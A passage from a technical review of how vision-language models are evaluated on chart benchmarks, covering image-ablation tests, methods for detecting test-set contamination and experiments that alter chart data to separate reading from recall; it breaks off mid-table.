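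The floor at zero can also hide leakage. GeminiPro-Vision scored 39.4% on MMMU without images, while its language model scored 42.9%, so its leakage counts as zero. If multimodal training had weakened the model's general ability enough to lower its score by ten points, and leaked items had raised it by six, the measured leakage would still be zero. Testing whether the measure detects contamination requires models whose training data is known.

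Adding images may also barely raise a model's score because the model can't do the task at all, rather than because it can answer without them. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three recent open models scored 0.0% on one task both with and without images.

### Results on charts

*See or Recall* (Li et al., 2025) reports the most detailed ablation of chart questions, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. One of its datasets was VLAT, a multiple-choice test designed to measure how well people understand charts. With the charts, GPT-4o answered 67.9% of the VLAT questions correctly, but it needed the chart for only 35.8% of the questions and could answer the other 32.1% from the question alone. On ChartQA, it answered 84.5% correctly, needing the chart for 68.5% and not for the other 16%.

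GPT-4o could have produced nearly half of its correct answers on VLAT and about a fifth of those on ChartQA without the chart. Multiple choice probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because GPT-4o still answered a substantial portion of questions without a chart when Li and colleagues gave it no options.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating models on a chart dataset should run a sanity check on it. Their check combines a decision tree, a fixed set of rules for interpreting results, with a table of the model's accuracy under the different conditions. It is meant to separate questions where the model uses the chart from those where factual recall helps or hurts it and those where it relies on a bias, such as a preference for a certain kind of answer.

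The basic test is to ask a model each question twice, once with the chart and once without it. If the model is right only with the chart, the chart made the difference. If it is right both times, recall or a guess could have been enough. If it is right only without the chart, it may have misread the chart or made a lucky guess without it. If it is wrong both times, either the question is too hard for it or it relied on remembered information that contradicts the chart.

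*What Do Chart Question Answering Benchmarks Measure?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested several VLMs on ChartQA and a subset derived from PlotQA, using the matching chart, no image or a distractor image. Removing the image caused the largest and most consistent losses on lookup questions, which ask for something the chart shows directly. The losses were smaller but still substantial on compositional questions, which combine several pieces of information. The effect varied on yes/no questions.

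The loss may be smaller on compositional questions because they are harder and models get fewer of them right even with the chart, not because models rely on the chart less. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of lookup questions and 60% of compositional ones with the charts, and 5% of each without them. It loses 85 points on lookup questions and 55 on compositional ones, but nearly all of its correct answers in both groups needed the chart.

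Yes/no questions are erratic for a different reason. A model can score well on them by accident. If 60% of the reference answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" without the image gets 60%, and one that always answers "no" gets 40%. Neither uses any knowledge of the charts, but their measured losses would differ by 20 points.

The distractor images in the ICML study also test whether any chart-like picture helps a model answer. The results suggest that it doesn't for lookup and compositional questions, where accuracy depended on having the right chart.

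Madaan and colleagues included ChartQA among 23 benchmarks, all in multiple-choice form. They replaced each image with a random one and took the majority vote of three open models. On ChartQA, the vote still beat chance by 11.69 points. The margin was similar for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs (12.19 points), and much higher for AI2D, a set of school science diagrams (34.94 points). Many AI2D questions are about textbook facts, such as how many layers the earth has.

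The same study also kept the chart and the answer options but replaced the question with one from another item. The models beat chance on ChartQA this way too. A likely explanation is that some of the wrong options don't appear on the chart, so a model can pick the one that does. Removing the image wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because it depends on the image.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on CharXiv with and without the charts. Fu and colleagues tested eight open VLMs on InfoVQA, a benchmark of infographics, and the models' average score fell from 66.0% to 16.9% without the images.

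| Benchmark | Model | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | GPT-4o | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| ChartQA | GPT-4o | 84.5% | 16% |
| CharXiv reasoning | GPT-4o | 47.1% | 10.8% |
| InfoVQA | Average of eight open VLMs | 66.0% | 16.9% |

For VLAT and ChartQA, the last column counts only questions that GPT-4o also answered correctly with the chart. The order is roughly what factual recall would predict, at least for ChartQA and CharXiv, the two benchmarks without answer options that GPT-4o was tested on. ChartQA's statistics are much better known than CharXiv's research results, so recall should help more on ChartQA. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can probably recall more of ChartQA's statistics.

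### Captions and extracted text

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026) examines how much of the chart a model needs, which is a separate question from whether it needs the chart at all. In the experiment, the same text-only model, Qwen3-8B, receives increasingly detailed descriptions of each image. The table shows the model's accuracy on a small sample of ChartQA's validation questions.

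| What the text-only model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1% |
| Plain text that software read from the image | 0% |
| That text plus layout, tables and measurements | 15% |
| A general caption by a small VLM | 21% |
| A caption by the same VLM after it had seen the question | 29% |
| Evidence the VLM collected with tools over several steps | 33% |

The small VLM scored 40% when it answered the questions directly. The higher scores have margins of error of about ten points either way, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. Even 40% is lower than VisionTaPas's score on ChartQA's test questions in 2022, which suggests that the set-up or the marking was unusually harsh.

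Differences in the models and the extracted text could explain why plain text scored 0% here, when Tang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get 74.1% on ChartQA from extracted text. Claude is a far stronger model, and it did the extraction itself, with notes on colour. The software in the newer study produced a string of words and numbers without the positions a model needs to match them up. If the text reads "China India 1.34 1.23", a model has to guess which number belongs to which country, and on a chart with twenty labels that becomes hopeless.

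### Comparison with other benchmarks

Chart questions depend on their images more than many other VLM benchmarks do. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the average score on MMMU fell only from 46.5% to 42.7% without the images. They call this loss divided by the original score "visual dependence", which is about 8% for MMMU and 74% for InfoVQA. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs they tested, the VLM did at least as well with a short caption as with the image.

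Stronger models show the same pattern on general and medical benchmarks. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on six of them, including MMMU-Pro and a radiology benchmark. For every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy gained with them. The models also described the missing images and reasoned from these descriptions as though they were real. None of the six was a chart benchmark, so these results don't show whether the same is true of ChartQA or CharXiv.

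Researchers can write questions that depend almost entirely on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that asks for the same information in several wordings. Open models answered 40–69% of its basic questions correctly with the images and only 5–9% without them.

Fu and colleagues interpret low visual dependence as a likely sign of leaked answers. Their best evidence is that one family of models, InternVL3.5, did slightly better on MMMU without images than with them, while others did worse without them. However, MMMU asks multiple-choice questions about college subjects, and a model that has learned accounting or biology from ordinary textbooks can eliminate some options without having seen the test. In their data, visual dependence also falls slightly as models get larger, from 73–74% for the smallest to 68–70% for the largest. Larger models know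 more and memorise more, so this decline is consistent with both general knowledge and leaked answers.

### Why a right answer without the chart doesn't prove memorisation

A model that answers correctly without the chart may be recalling facts, as it could for China and Indonesia. It may also have learned which answers are common. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* found that models without images often gave the same answer every time, and that this answer matched a frequent label. The open model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout.

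Models rarely indicate that they are guessing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open VLMs an "unknown" option. Without an image, six essentially never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. A score obtained without images therefore includes many guesses, some of which will be right.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the role of luck by gradually degrading the image and counting only answers that never change. This is better at finding answers that don't depend on the lost detail, but it can't identify where they came from, because a memorised answer, a known fact and a habitual "yes" would all stay the same.

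Memorisation is more plausible when the answer is specific and the facts are obscure. If a model correctly answers the CharXiv question about tungsten and zirconium without the chart, it probably didn't rely on general knowledge. But it could have guessed, because contour lines usually have round values. A long run of correct answers to questions like this would be much harder to explain unless the model had been exposed to the test.

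GPT-4o can answer 16% of ChartQA questions both with and without the chart, but it may still read the chart for some or all of them when it has one. Li and colleagues make this point about their own results. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as only a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether a model used the image.

### Why a wrong answer without the chart doesn't rule it out

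If accuracy falls to chance without the charts, that doesn't prove the model was reading them. Removing a chart removes both its data and the information about which chart the question refers to. "What is the value of the tallest bar?" could refer to millions of charts. A model that knows China's population, or has memorised this exact test item, can't use that knowledge until something identifies what the question is about. The title and labels can do that, as Li and colleagues note, and perhaps the colours and layout can too.

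*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* goes too far in arguing that the difference between scores with and without images can't be due to memorised world knowledge, on the grounds that only the image changes. The image itself could prompt the model to recall what it has memorised. We can't rule this out for charts that have been online for years and have their subject printed at the top.

Testing a model with an unrelated chart can't distinguish visual reasoning from recall, because it also removes the cue that could trigger recall. The ICML study's distractor results show that models need the matching chart, but a model that recognised the chart and recalled a stored answer would need it too. A caption, by contrast, may contain enough of the title to trigger recall, so a model could answer correctly without using any data the caption describes.

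Lan and colleagues' tests on photographs suggest that a model can need an image and still make little use of its details. Without images, all seven of their models fell to near chance on three benchmarks. One of these, POPE, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When the team deleted a random 75% of the image tokens (the pieces of encoded image that the language model receives), two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE. The remaining tokens may have carried some information from the deleted ones, but the models were also surprisingly robust when the team blacked out or added noise to the photographs themselves.

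In a more direct test, the team used an image editor to replace the object named in each question with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the object. A baseball field, for example, makes a baseball glove likely whether or not one is visible. An ordinary image ablation would not detect this reliance on context, because removing the photograph also removes the scene.

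A model could recognise a familiar population graph from its title and country names, then answer from memory without measuring the bars. Its score would drop sharply without the chart, as would the score of a model that reads every bar. This ambiguity especially affects CharXiv, because many of its questions mean little without the figure. GPT-4o's low score without the figures doesn't show how it used them when it had them. To separate reading from recall, an experimenter has to change the data but keep the title, labels and layout, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

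## Can contamination be detected from a model's answers alone?

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still query the model and look for signs that it was trained on the test. Each of the main methods assumes that a model responds differently to memorised items, for example by completing them word for word or answering them with more confidence. These assumptions often fail for vision-language models. The best evidence comes from researchers who deliberately trained models on test sets and then checked which methods detected the contamination.

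### Completing a truncated question

The most intuitive test gives a model the start of a test question and asks for the rest. A model that has memorized the text may continue it word for word, whereas other models usually won't. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applies this test to maths problems and measures how closely the continuation matches the original wording. It also measures how often the continuation contains the right answer when the model has seen only part of the problem, such as the first 60%.

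In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in a benchmark of illustrated questions from Korean exams. They gave three models from late 2025 the image and the first 35% of each question, and had another model rate the continuations from 0 to 100 for faithfulness to the original. They used only questions longer than 150 tokens (word pieces), because short exam questions often begin with generic instructions. In a second run, they added the exam's name and year in case this helped the models recall the text.

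GPT-5-Mini refused to continue at least 94% of the time on every exam, and Gemini 3 Pro at least 79%. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often, but its average ratings were only 7 to 19, and naming the exam didn't consistently raise them. Lee and colleagues found no strong evidence of memorisation, but acknowledge they can't rule out exposure.

A refusal is weak evidence of a clean benchmark because it doesn't show what a model has stored. Memorised questions were also unlikely to remain in KMMMU, because the team discarded every question that any of four models answered correctly. Two of those were earlier Gemini models, so if Google's training data had included a question with its answer, this filter would probably have removed it.

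A model can also train on a text without being able to recite it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports completion tests on some of the most widely copied public data tables. On two, a census table and the Titanic passenger list, every model reconstructed almost nothing, although the paper's own test found contamination. On a table of iris measurements, one model completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and another only 5.

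Looser versions of the test can err in the other direction, by flagging questions a model hasn't seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid a word or an answer option in 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and asked six text models to fill it in. It flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average, but it counted partial matches as well as exact ones. One model, DeepSeek-R1, partly reproduced 76.6% of the hidden options but never reproduced a hidden question word exactly. If three options name amendments to the US constitution, a model can guess that the fourth does too without having seen the question.

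Most chart questions are too short to test for contamination by giving a model the start of a question and checking whether it can complete the rest. The first 35% of "Which had more people, China or Indonesia?" is "Which had", which could begin millions of questions.

### Confidence in the original wording

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, look for a difference in confidence instead. A language model first rewrites each test question in other words, leaving the answer unchanged. The tested model answers both versions, and after each answer the researchers ask it whether that answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "Yes" is its confidence. A paired t-test then checks whether the model is more confident on the original wordings. For *n* questions, the statistic is

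*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*)

where *d̄* is the average difference in confidence (original minus rewritten) and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Zhang and colleagues flag a benchmark as contaminated if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

The method was designed to meet five requirements. It should work without the training data, give stable results when the settings change in reasonable ways, and not need a threshold adjusted for each benchmark. It should also work when the memorised text is very short, and whether the model trained on the questions and answers or on the answers alone.

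The last of these matters a lot for VLMs. If *x* is a question and *y* its answer, training on both makes the whole text more probable, and

log *P*(*x*, *y*) = log *P*(*x*) + log *P*(*y* | *x*).

Instruction tuning often trains only the probability of the answer given the question. The probability of the question text itself, *P*(*x*), may not increase, so a test for familiarity with the wording can miss the contamination even if the model has learned every answer.

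To check their method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the answers to 1,000 questions newer than the models. The test flagged those questions but not 400 others from the same benchmark, and it flagged nothing in the original models.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, introduced an automated replacement for MMBench, a general VLM benchmark, with recent images and newly written questions. To see whether it showed less sign of memorisation, they applied PaCoST to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from early 2025, on both benchmarks and on versions of MMBench with edited images. The effect size in the table is the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

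| Benchmark | Average difference in confidence | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.012 | 0.097 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| MMBench-Live | 0.006 | 0.059 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| MMBench with edited images | 0.038–0.042 | 0.19–0.22 | below 10⁻¹¹ |

The new benchmark shows a smaller difference than the old one, but by PaCoST's rule it is also contaminated. That can't be right. Qwen2.5-VL can't have trained on the new benchmark's questions, because GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, and both came out months after Qwen2.5-VL. Something else must make Qwen2.5-VL slightly more confident on the original questions than on the rewrites. The rewrites might just be a little clumsier.

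A tiny difference like this becomes significant with enough questions, because *t* equals the effect size multiplied by √*n*. With about 5,900 questions, an effect size of 0.059 gives a *t* of roughly 4.5, which is highly significant. With 400 questions, the same effect would give a *t* of about 1.2, and the benchmark would appear uncontaminated.

The result for the edited images is also hard to explain by memorisation. Editing should make the items less familiar, yet it roughly doubled the effect. Liu and colleagues call the test a proxy that mainly responds to memorised text and can't identify leaked images, and they use it only to compare benchmarks.

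PaCoST can also miss memorisation if a model is equally confident on the original questions and the rewrites. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that solved a rephrased problem, then produced a full worked solution from a few keywords. In Singh's experiments with leaked database and Python tasks, rewording the tasks also removed almost none of the benefit of the leak.

In a related test, the Data Contamination Quiz, the model has to pick the original question from a set of paraphrases. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used it and found negligible contamination, but notes that the quiz prompt normally names a well-known benchmark, whereas the Polish dataset was new and not well known. Zhang and colleagues object that reordering the choices changes the quiz's results.

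### Shuffled options and masked words

In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) introduced MM-Detect, a pair of tests for VLMs. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffle the options so that the correct one moves. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" will then do worse. For image captions, they translate the caption into Chinese and back to get a paraphrase, hide key words in both versions, and ask the model to fill them in while looking at the image. A model that can complete the original but not the paraphrase has probably seen the original.

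They tried the first test on versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, that they had trained on 1,340 test questions from the school-science benchmark ScienceQA. Shuffling the answer options left the clean model's score almost unchanged (61.4% before and 61.5% after). The contaminated versions scored 69.4–71.5% before shuffling and 66.9–68.1% after it. The test therefore separated them from the clean model, but they kept about two thirds of the points they had gained from the leak. The contaminated versions seem to have learned mostly what the right answer was, and only partly its position in the list.

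Song and colleagues then tested twelve existing models and concluded that commercial ones were more contaminated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions. However, nobody outside Anthropic has a clean version of that model for comparison. Models can also be sensitive to the order of options for other reasons, such as a bias towards the first one.

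The thresholds are also very small. A drop of 0.2 points, or fewer than three of the 1,340 test questions, counts as minor leakage. Song and colleagues also suggest counting the questions that a model gets right before shuffling and wrong after. The public version of LLaVA-1.5-7B switched from right to wrong on 10.5% of the test questions even though its overall score rose by 1.3 points, so many of these switches must be ordinary inconsistency.

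ChartQA and CharXiv have neither answer options to shuffle nor captions to mask, so MM-Detect doesn't apply to either without changes.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular item was in a model's training data, usually from the model's output probabilities. It assumes that a model is more certain about items it trained on. Researchers evaluate these methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random training item higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

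*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported an AUROC of up to 0.82 on its own test set. The training images in that set were older photographs, while the unseen images were either recent photographs from Flickr or pictures made by an image generator. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, suspected that the methods were only telling these kinds of image apart. They trained a simple classifier on the images alone, without access to any VLM, so it could not have detected what a VLM had memorised. It still reached 0.949 on the Flickr set and 0.729 on the set with generated pictures.

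Miyamoto and colleagues then trained their own VLM entirely on public data, so they knew which images it had seen. They matched 3,000 of these images with 3,000 unseen ones from the same period and similar sources. Scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 for the image-only classifier and to about 0.5 for the membership inference methods.

This mistake would be especially easy to make with charts. To test whether a model had trained on ChartQA, someone might compare its behaviour on ChartQA's charts and on newly published ones. A method could separate the two groups perfectly from the dates on the axes, because the old charts stop around 2020 and the new ones run to 2025. Publishers also change their house styles, which could help distinguish the groups.

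*Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) describes contamination checks on plots of scientific measurements, which are closer to CharXiv's figures. The researchers searched 2,152 responses for details that were in the source files but not in the plot, such as sample numbers, and found none. They also compared the probabilities a model assigned to the real data and to randomly generated data in the same format. The real data was far more probable, but they considered this uninformative because real measurements are more predictable than random ones anyway.

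The paper's most convincing check compared dates. One of its datasets came out in April 2025, after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so GPT-4o can't have memorised it. The same check can't rule out memorisation of ChartQA, which is older than any current model.

### An experiment with deliberately contaminated models

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of contamination detectors for VLMs. They trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on test sets and then checked which detectors flagged the models as contaminated.

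They set three requirements for a detector:

- **Practicality.** It must work without a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the training data, using only the model's answers.
- **Reliability.** It must catch contaminated models regardless of how the developer fine-tuned them.
- **Consistency.** Its signal must get stronger the more often the model has seen the test items.

For the third requirement, an item's degree of contamination is the number of its copies in the training data multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. An item with one copy in the data and three epochs of training has a degree of 3.

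Park and colleagues used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA, whose questions are meant to require the image. They trained each model for one to three epochs, in four ways. The first updated all the weights, the second updated only the language model, and the third updated the language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder. The fourth used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

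Their own detector changes the image so that a different answer becomes correct. One example is a photograph of a road sign with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" and the options 25, 35 and 45. The original answer is 35. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks one of the other options at random as the new answer, here 45.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of an image in which the new answer would be correct. It sees the question, the old answer and the new one, so that the description emphasises what has to change.
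3. An image generator draws a new picture from this description. It also receives an outline of the edges in the original, which keeps the composition much the same.
4. A person checks that the question has one clear answer in the new picture, and otherwise discards it.

Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the edited items than on the originals. A model that reads the sign should do about equally well on both, but one that has memorised "35" for this road will get the edited version wrong.

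The table shows some of their results on the 495 MMStar items that remained after the check. Training the contaminated versions updated only the language model in Qwen2-VL and used LoRA for LLaVA.

| Model | Original items | Edited items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, one epoch | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, three epochs | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |
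| LLaVA, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, one epoch | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA, three epochs | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |

After three epochs, Qwen2-VL answered 490 of the 495 original items correctly but only 277 of the edited ones, so at least 213 items went from right to wrong when the image changed. The clean model answered 307 of the original items and 387 of the edited ones correctly.

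The paper's main results attribute the contaminated Qwen2-VL figures to training on MMStar, but an appendix gives the same figures for a model trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. For training on MMStar alone, the appendix lists 97.2% and 49.1% after three epochs. Either way, the drop is well over 40 points.

The contaminated Qwen2-VL also answered 110 fewer edited items correctly than the clean one, so the training did more than add memorised answers to its existing skill. The model may have learned to answer from memory when it previously used the picture. Heavy fine-tuning on a small dataset can also damage a model's general ability, which would lower its score on the edited items even without recall. Giving another copy equally heavy fine-tuning on unrelated questions would help separate these explanations.

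The rule caught every contaminated version on both benchmarks. It still worked when the team trained the models on paraphrased questions, and when real photographs replaced generated ones. On NaturalBench, which pairs photographs that have different answers to the same question, contaminated versions of LLaVA scored up to 46 points lower on the unseen photographs than on the ones they had trained on.

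### Why earlier detectors failed

Park and colleagues ran several older methods on the same contaminated models, and the methods based on text did worst. One of these, guided prompting, has a model complete a test item, much like the truncated-question test. With guided prompting on RealWorldQA, the clean Qwen2-VL scored 38.4%. The contaminated versions trained with LoRA scored 46–50%, but those that had only their language model updated scored 10–15%, so training on the test had made them worse at completing it. Zhang and colleagues' point about answer-only training may explain part of that fall, since fine-tuning on short answers teaches a model to produce letters like "B" and can make it less likely to continue a question.

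Another method compares the probability a model assigns to the test text in its original order and when shuffled, and gives a p-value. On MMStar, the p-value for the clean Qwen2-VL was 0.006, which would count as strong evidence of contamination. For the six contaminated versions of LLaVA tested this way, it was between 0.07 and 0.24, so all of them would pass as clean at the usual threshold of 0.05.

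CircularEval rotates the answer options and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Clean models also lose points under this stricter marking, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of contamination without a clean version for comparison. On MMStar, the clean Qwen2-VL and a version trained on the test for two epochs both lost 6.06 points.

Choice confusion makes the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. A model that understands the question should improve, while one that has memorised the original may not. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA gained 34 points. Its six contaminated versions also gained, but only by 1 to 21 points, so a rule that flags only drops in score missed all of them. Multi-modal leakage, the comparison of text-only scores before and after training, also needs a clean model and missed one of the contaminated versions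 of LLaVA.

Several of these methods showed some difference between clean and contaminated models, but an outsider with only one model and no knowledge of its history couldn't have told whether it was contaminated.

### Would the rule work for charts?

The rule depends on the edited items being no harder than the originals. Park and colleagues' edited items were often easier, because the generator tends to make the important detail more prominent. In one example, it turned a small, barely legible traffic sign into a large, clear one. Easier items keep clean models from being wrongly flagged, but they also hide light contamination. The clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on the edited MMStar items, so leakage would have to more than cancel that gain before the rule flagged the model.

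On RealWorldQA, the clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points, or four questions out of 440. With a margin this small, slightly harder edits could make a clean model look contaminated. Park and colleagues also tested four models they hadn't contaminated, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four scored higher on the edited items. But they had to assume these models were clean, so the result can't confirm that the rule identifies clean models correctly.

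Charts pose an additional problem because many show well-known facts. Making Indonesia's population larger than China's contradicts such a fact, while changing a speed limit from 35 to 45 does not. Suppose a model that has never seen the benchmark answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, 10 of them by recalling facts rather than reading the chart. If the charts are edited to contradict those facts, the model may lose those 10 and score 75. The rule would then wrongly flag it as contaminated.

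Image generators are also a poor tool for charts. Park and colleagues had to discard about two thirds of the MMStar items and more than 40% of the RealWorldQA items. They report that the generator often gets text and complex geometry wrong, and charts consist of little else. If an axis label is garbled or a bar doesn't reach its printed value, the question no longer has a clear answer. Redrawing the chart from code, as in the Chartographer study, avoids these errors and gives exact control over the data.

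Most chart questions also have no answer options, and Park and colleagues' rule was weaker on open-ended answers. They asked LLaVA to describe 500 generated images and had GPT-4o judge whether each description fitted the image or its altered counterpart. The rule missed three of the twelve contaminated versions, and all three had been trained for a single epoch.

The biggest doubt concerns the amount of exposure to the test. In the main experiments, the models trained almost entirely on the test, whereas a model that picks up CharXiv's questions from a web crawl sees them among trillions of other words. In the one experiment closer to this, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained for one epoch. That model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the edited ones, while the clean model scored 52.1% and 56.4%.

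The rule flagged this model too, but the drop was only eight questions out of 440, or 1.8 points. If a quarter of the items switched between right and wrong for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, which is larger than the drop. The leak also hadn't raised the model's score on the original items. That is somewhat reassuring about light contamination in small models, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rule can detect a diluted leak that does inflate a score.

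Later training can probably weaken the signals further, because it changes the same weights that store a memorised answer, and developers now do a great deal of training after pretraining. In Park and colleagues' main experiments, the test items were among the last data the models were trained on, which should make them easy to detect. Song and colleagues inserted their ScienceQA questions early, in the middle or late in LLaVA's instruction tuning, and shuffling the options then lowered the models' scores by 3.4, 2.1 and 3.3 points respectively. These results give no sign that the effect of early exposure fades within one stage of training, but they don't show what happens after several further stages, and each position was tested with only one model.

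No published study appears to have deliberately trained a VLM on chart test items and then tried to detect the contamination. Park and colleagues used a mixture of six benchmarks that included MathVista and MMMU, which both contain some charts, but they tested detection only on MMStar and RealWorldQA. For text, *Hubble* (2025) provides language models whose training data deliberately included test sets. Without similar models for charts, we don't know how much a given amount of leakage would lower a model's score when the data in a chart changes, or how often an uncontaminated model would show the same drop.

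## What happens when the data in a chart is changed?

Changing a chart's data while keeping its title, labels and question makes a remembered answer wrong. Researchers have run similar tests since 2024, but some early ones changed the questions or used different charts, so they are weak evidence about memorization.

In the CharXiv paper, Wang and colleagues made two modified versions of a set of 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA. One version kept the charts but had new questions that didn't follow the old templates. The other kept the types of question but replaced the charts with similarly complex ones from arXiv. Most of the seven open models they tested, which had been trained on the training splits of DVQA and ChartQA, did much worse on both versions. The largest drop was SPHINX V2's, from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions. Commercial models scored about the same on the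 modified versions as on the original questions.

The commercial models scored about the same on the modified sets as on the originals, which suggests that the modified sets weren't much harder. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the open models had learned the old benchmarks' style from the training splits, which would not count as contamination.

In *EvoChart*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) wrote 103 basic questions about charts from ChartQA's training split. Models scored more than 40% lower on them than on ChartQA itself. Many of these models had probably trained on the same charts, so having seen a chart evidently didn't prepare them for simple new questions about it.

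In *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) redrew the 12 charts in VLAT, a test of how well people understand charts. The new charts had randomised values and no printed numbers, and each of the test's 53 questions had a different right answer from before. In early 2024, they asked GPT-4 and Gemini each question 120 times, varying the order of the options. GPT-4 beat chance on only 25 questions and Gemini on 24.

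Some of the scores were far below chance. When asked which Asian country in a bar chart had the fastest internet, GPT-4 was right 0% of the time and Gemini 1%, while random choice would have given 25%. Something must have drawn both models to a wrong option, probably knowledge of real internet speeds, memory of the original VLAT item, or both, since the new chart contradicted both. In a pilot test, the models couldn't extract accurate data even from simple bar charts without printed values, so they may have fallen back on what they knew.

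### Turning a chart into code

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, applied a more controlled version of the test to newer models and to ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. They convert each chart into code, so that a program can redraw it with any data. Each question then has twelve charts: the original, a reconstruction that shows the original data, and ten altered charts that show new data. The method has five steps:

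1. **Reconstruction.** GPT-5.2 looks at the chart and writes a structured record of its data, along with a Python function that draws a chart from that record. For the chart of four countries' populations, the record would hold the four names and the four figures.
2. **Correction.** A program draws the chart, and the model compares the result with the original, lists the differences and revises the data or the code. This can go on for up to five rounds.
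3. **Human checks.** Reviewers deal with problems that the model can't fix, such as overlapping labels or unreadable values. They reject a reconstruction if it has lost the information that the question asks about.
4. **New data.** GPT-5.2 writes a data generator for the chart, which a program runs with ten different random seeds. The generator has to change things like rankings and trends, not just add small amounts of noise, while keeping the data plausible for the subject.
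5. **New answers.** GPT-5.2 also writes code that calculates the right answer from the data. The question normally stays the same word for word, with small edits only where the new data would make it unanswerable.

If code calculates the answers from the data, nobody has to read thousands of new charts by hand. But one mistake in a question's code can produce wrong reference answers for several of its altered charts.

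Jiang and colleagues sampled 462 questions from the validation and development splits of the three benchmarks and kept 440 (150 from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv and 142 from ChartMuseum), covering 321 charts. The charts they left out were mostly very dense plots or unusual designs, such as energy-flow diagrams with many crossing paths, so the results may not apply to those. They tested nine commercial models and six open ones, all older than the models that now lead the benchmarks. Each model saw only the image and the question, and gave a brief rationale followed by an answer. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the answer matched the reference answer, and accepted close approximations for values read off an axis.

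### The accuracy measures

Original accuracy, reconstruction accuracy and variant accuracy are the shares of correct answers on the original charts, the reconstructions and the altered charts. The relative variant change compares the first with the last:

relative change = 100 × (variant accuracy − original accuracy) / original accuracy

On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 15 percentage points, from 70.4% on the original charts to 55.4% on the variants. This is a relative change of −21.3% (−15.0 / 70.4). The same point loss produces a larger relative change when the original accuracy is lower. GPT-4o lost 5.8 points on the same benchmark, from 34.5% to 28.7%, but its relative change is −16.7%.

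Conditional variant accuracy is accuracy on altered charts, counting only questions the model got right on the original chart. GPT-5.4 answered 100 of the 142 original ChartMuseum questions correctly. Its conditional accuracy on the 1,000 altered charts for those 100 questions was 63.4%. Jiang and colleagues rely on this measure most because it tests whether success on one chart carries over to others like it. They also check whether each wrong answer repeats the model's original answer.

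### Accuracy on the altered charts

The table shows the average accuracy of each group of models, in percent.

| Benchmark | Models | Original | Reconstruction | Altered | Altered, if right on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 91.6 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| ChartQA | Open | 83.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 59.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| CharXiv | Open | 35.2 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 47.3 |
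| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 56.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 57.9 |
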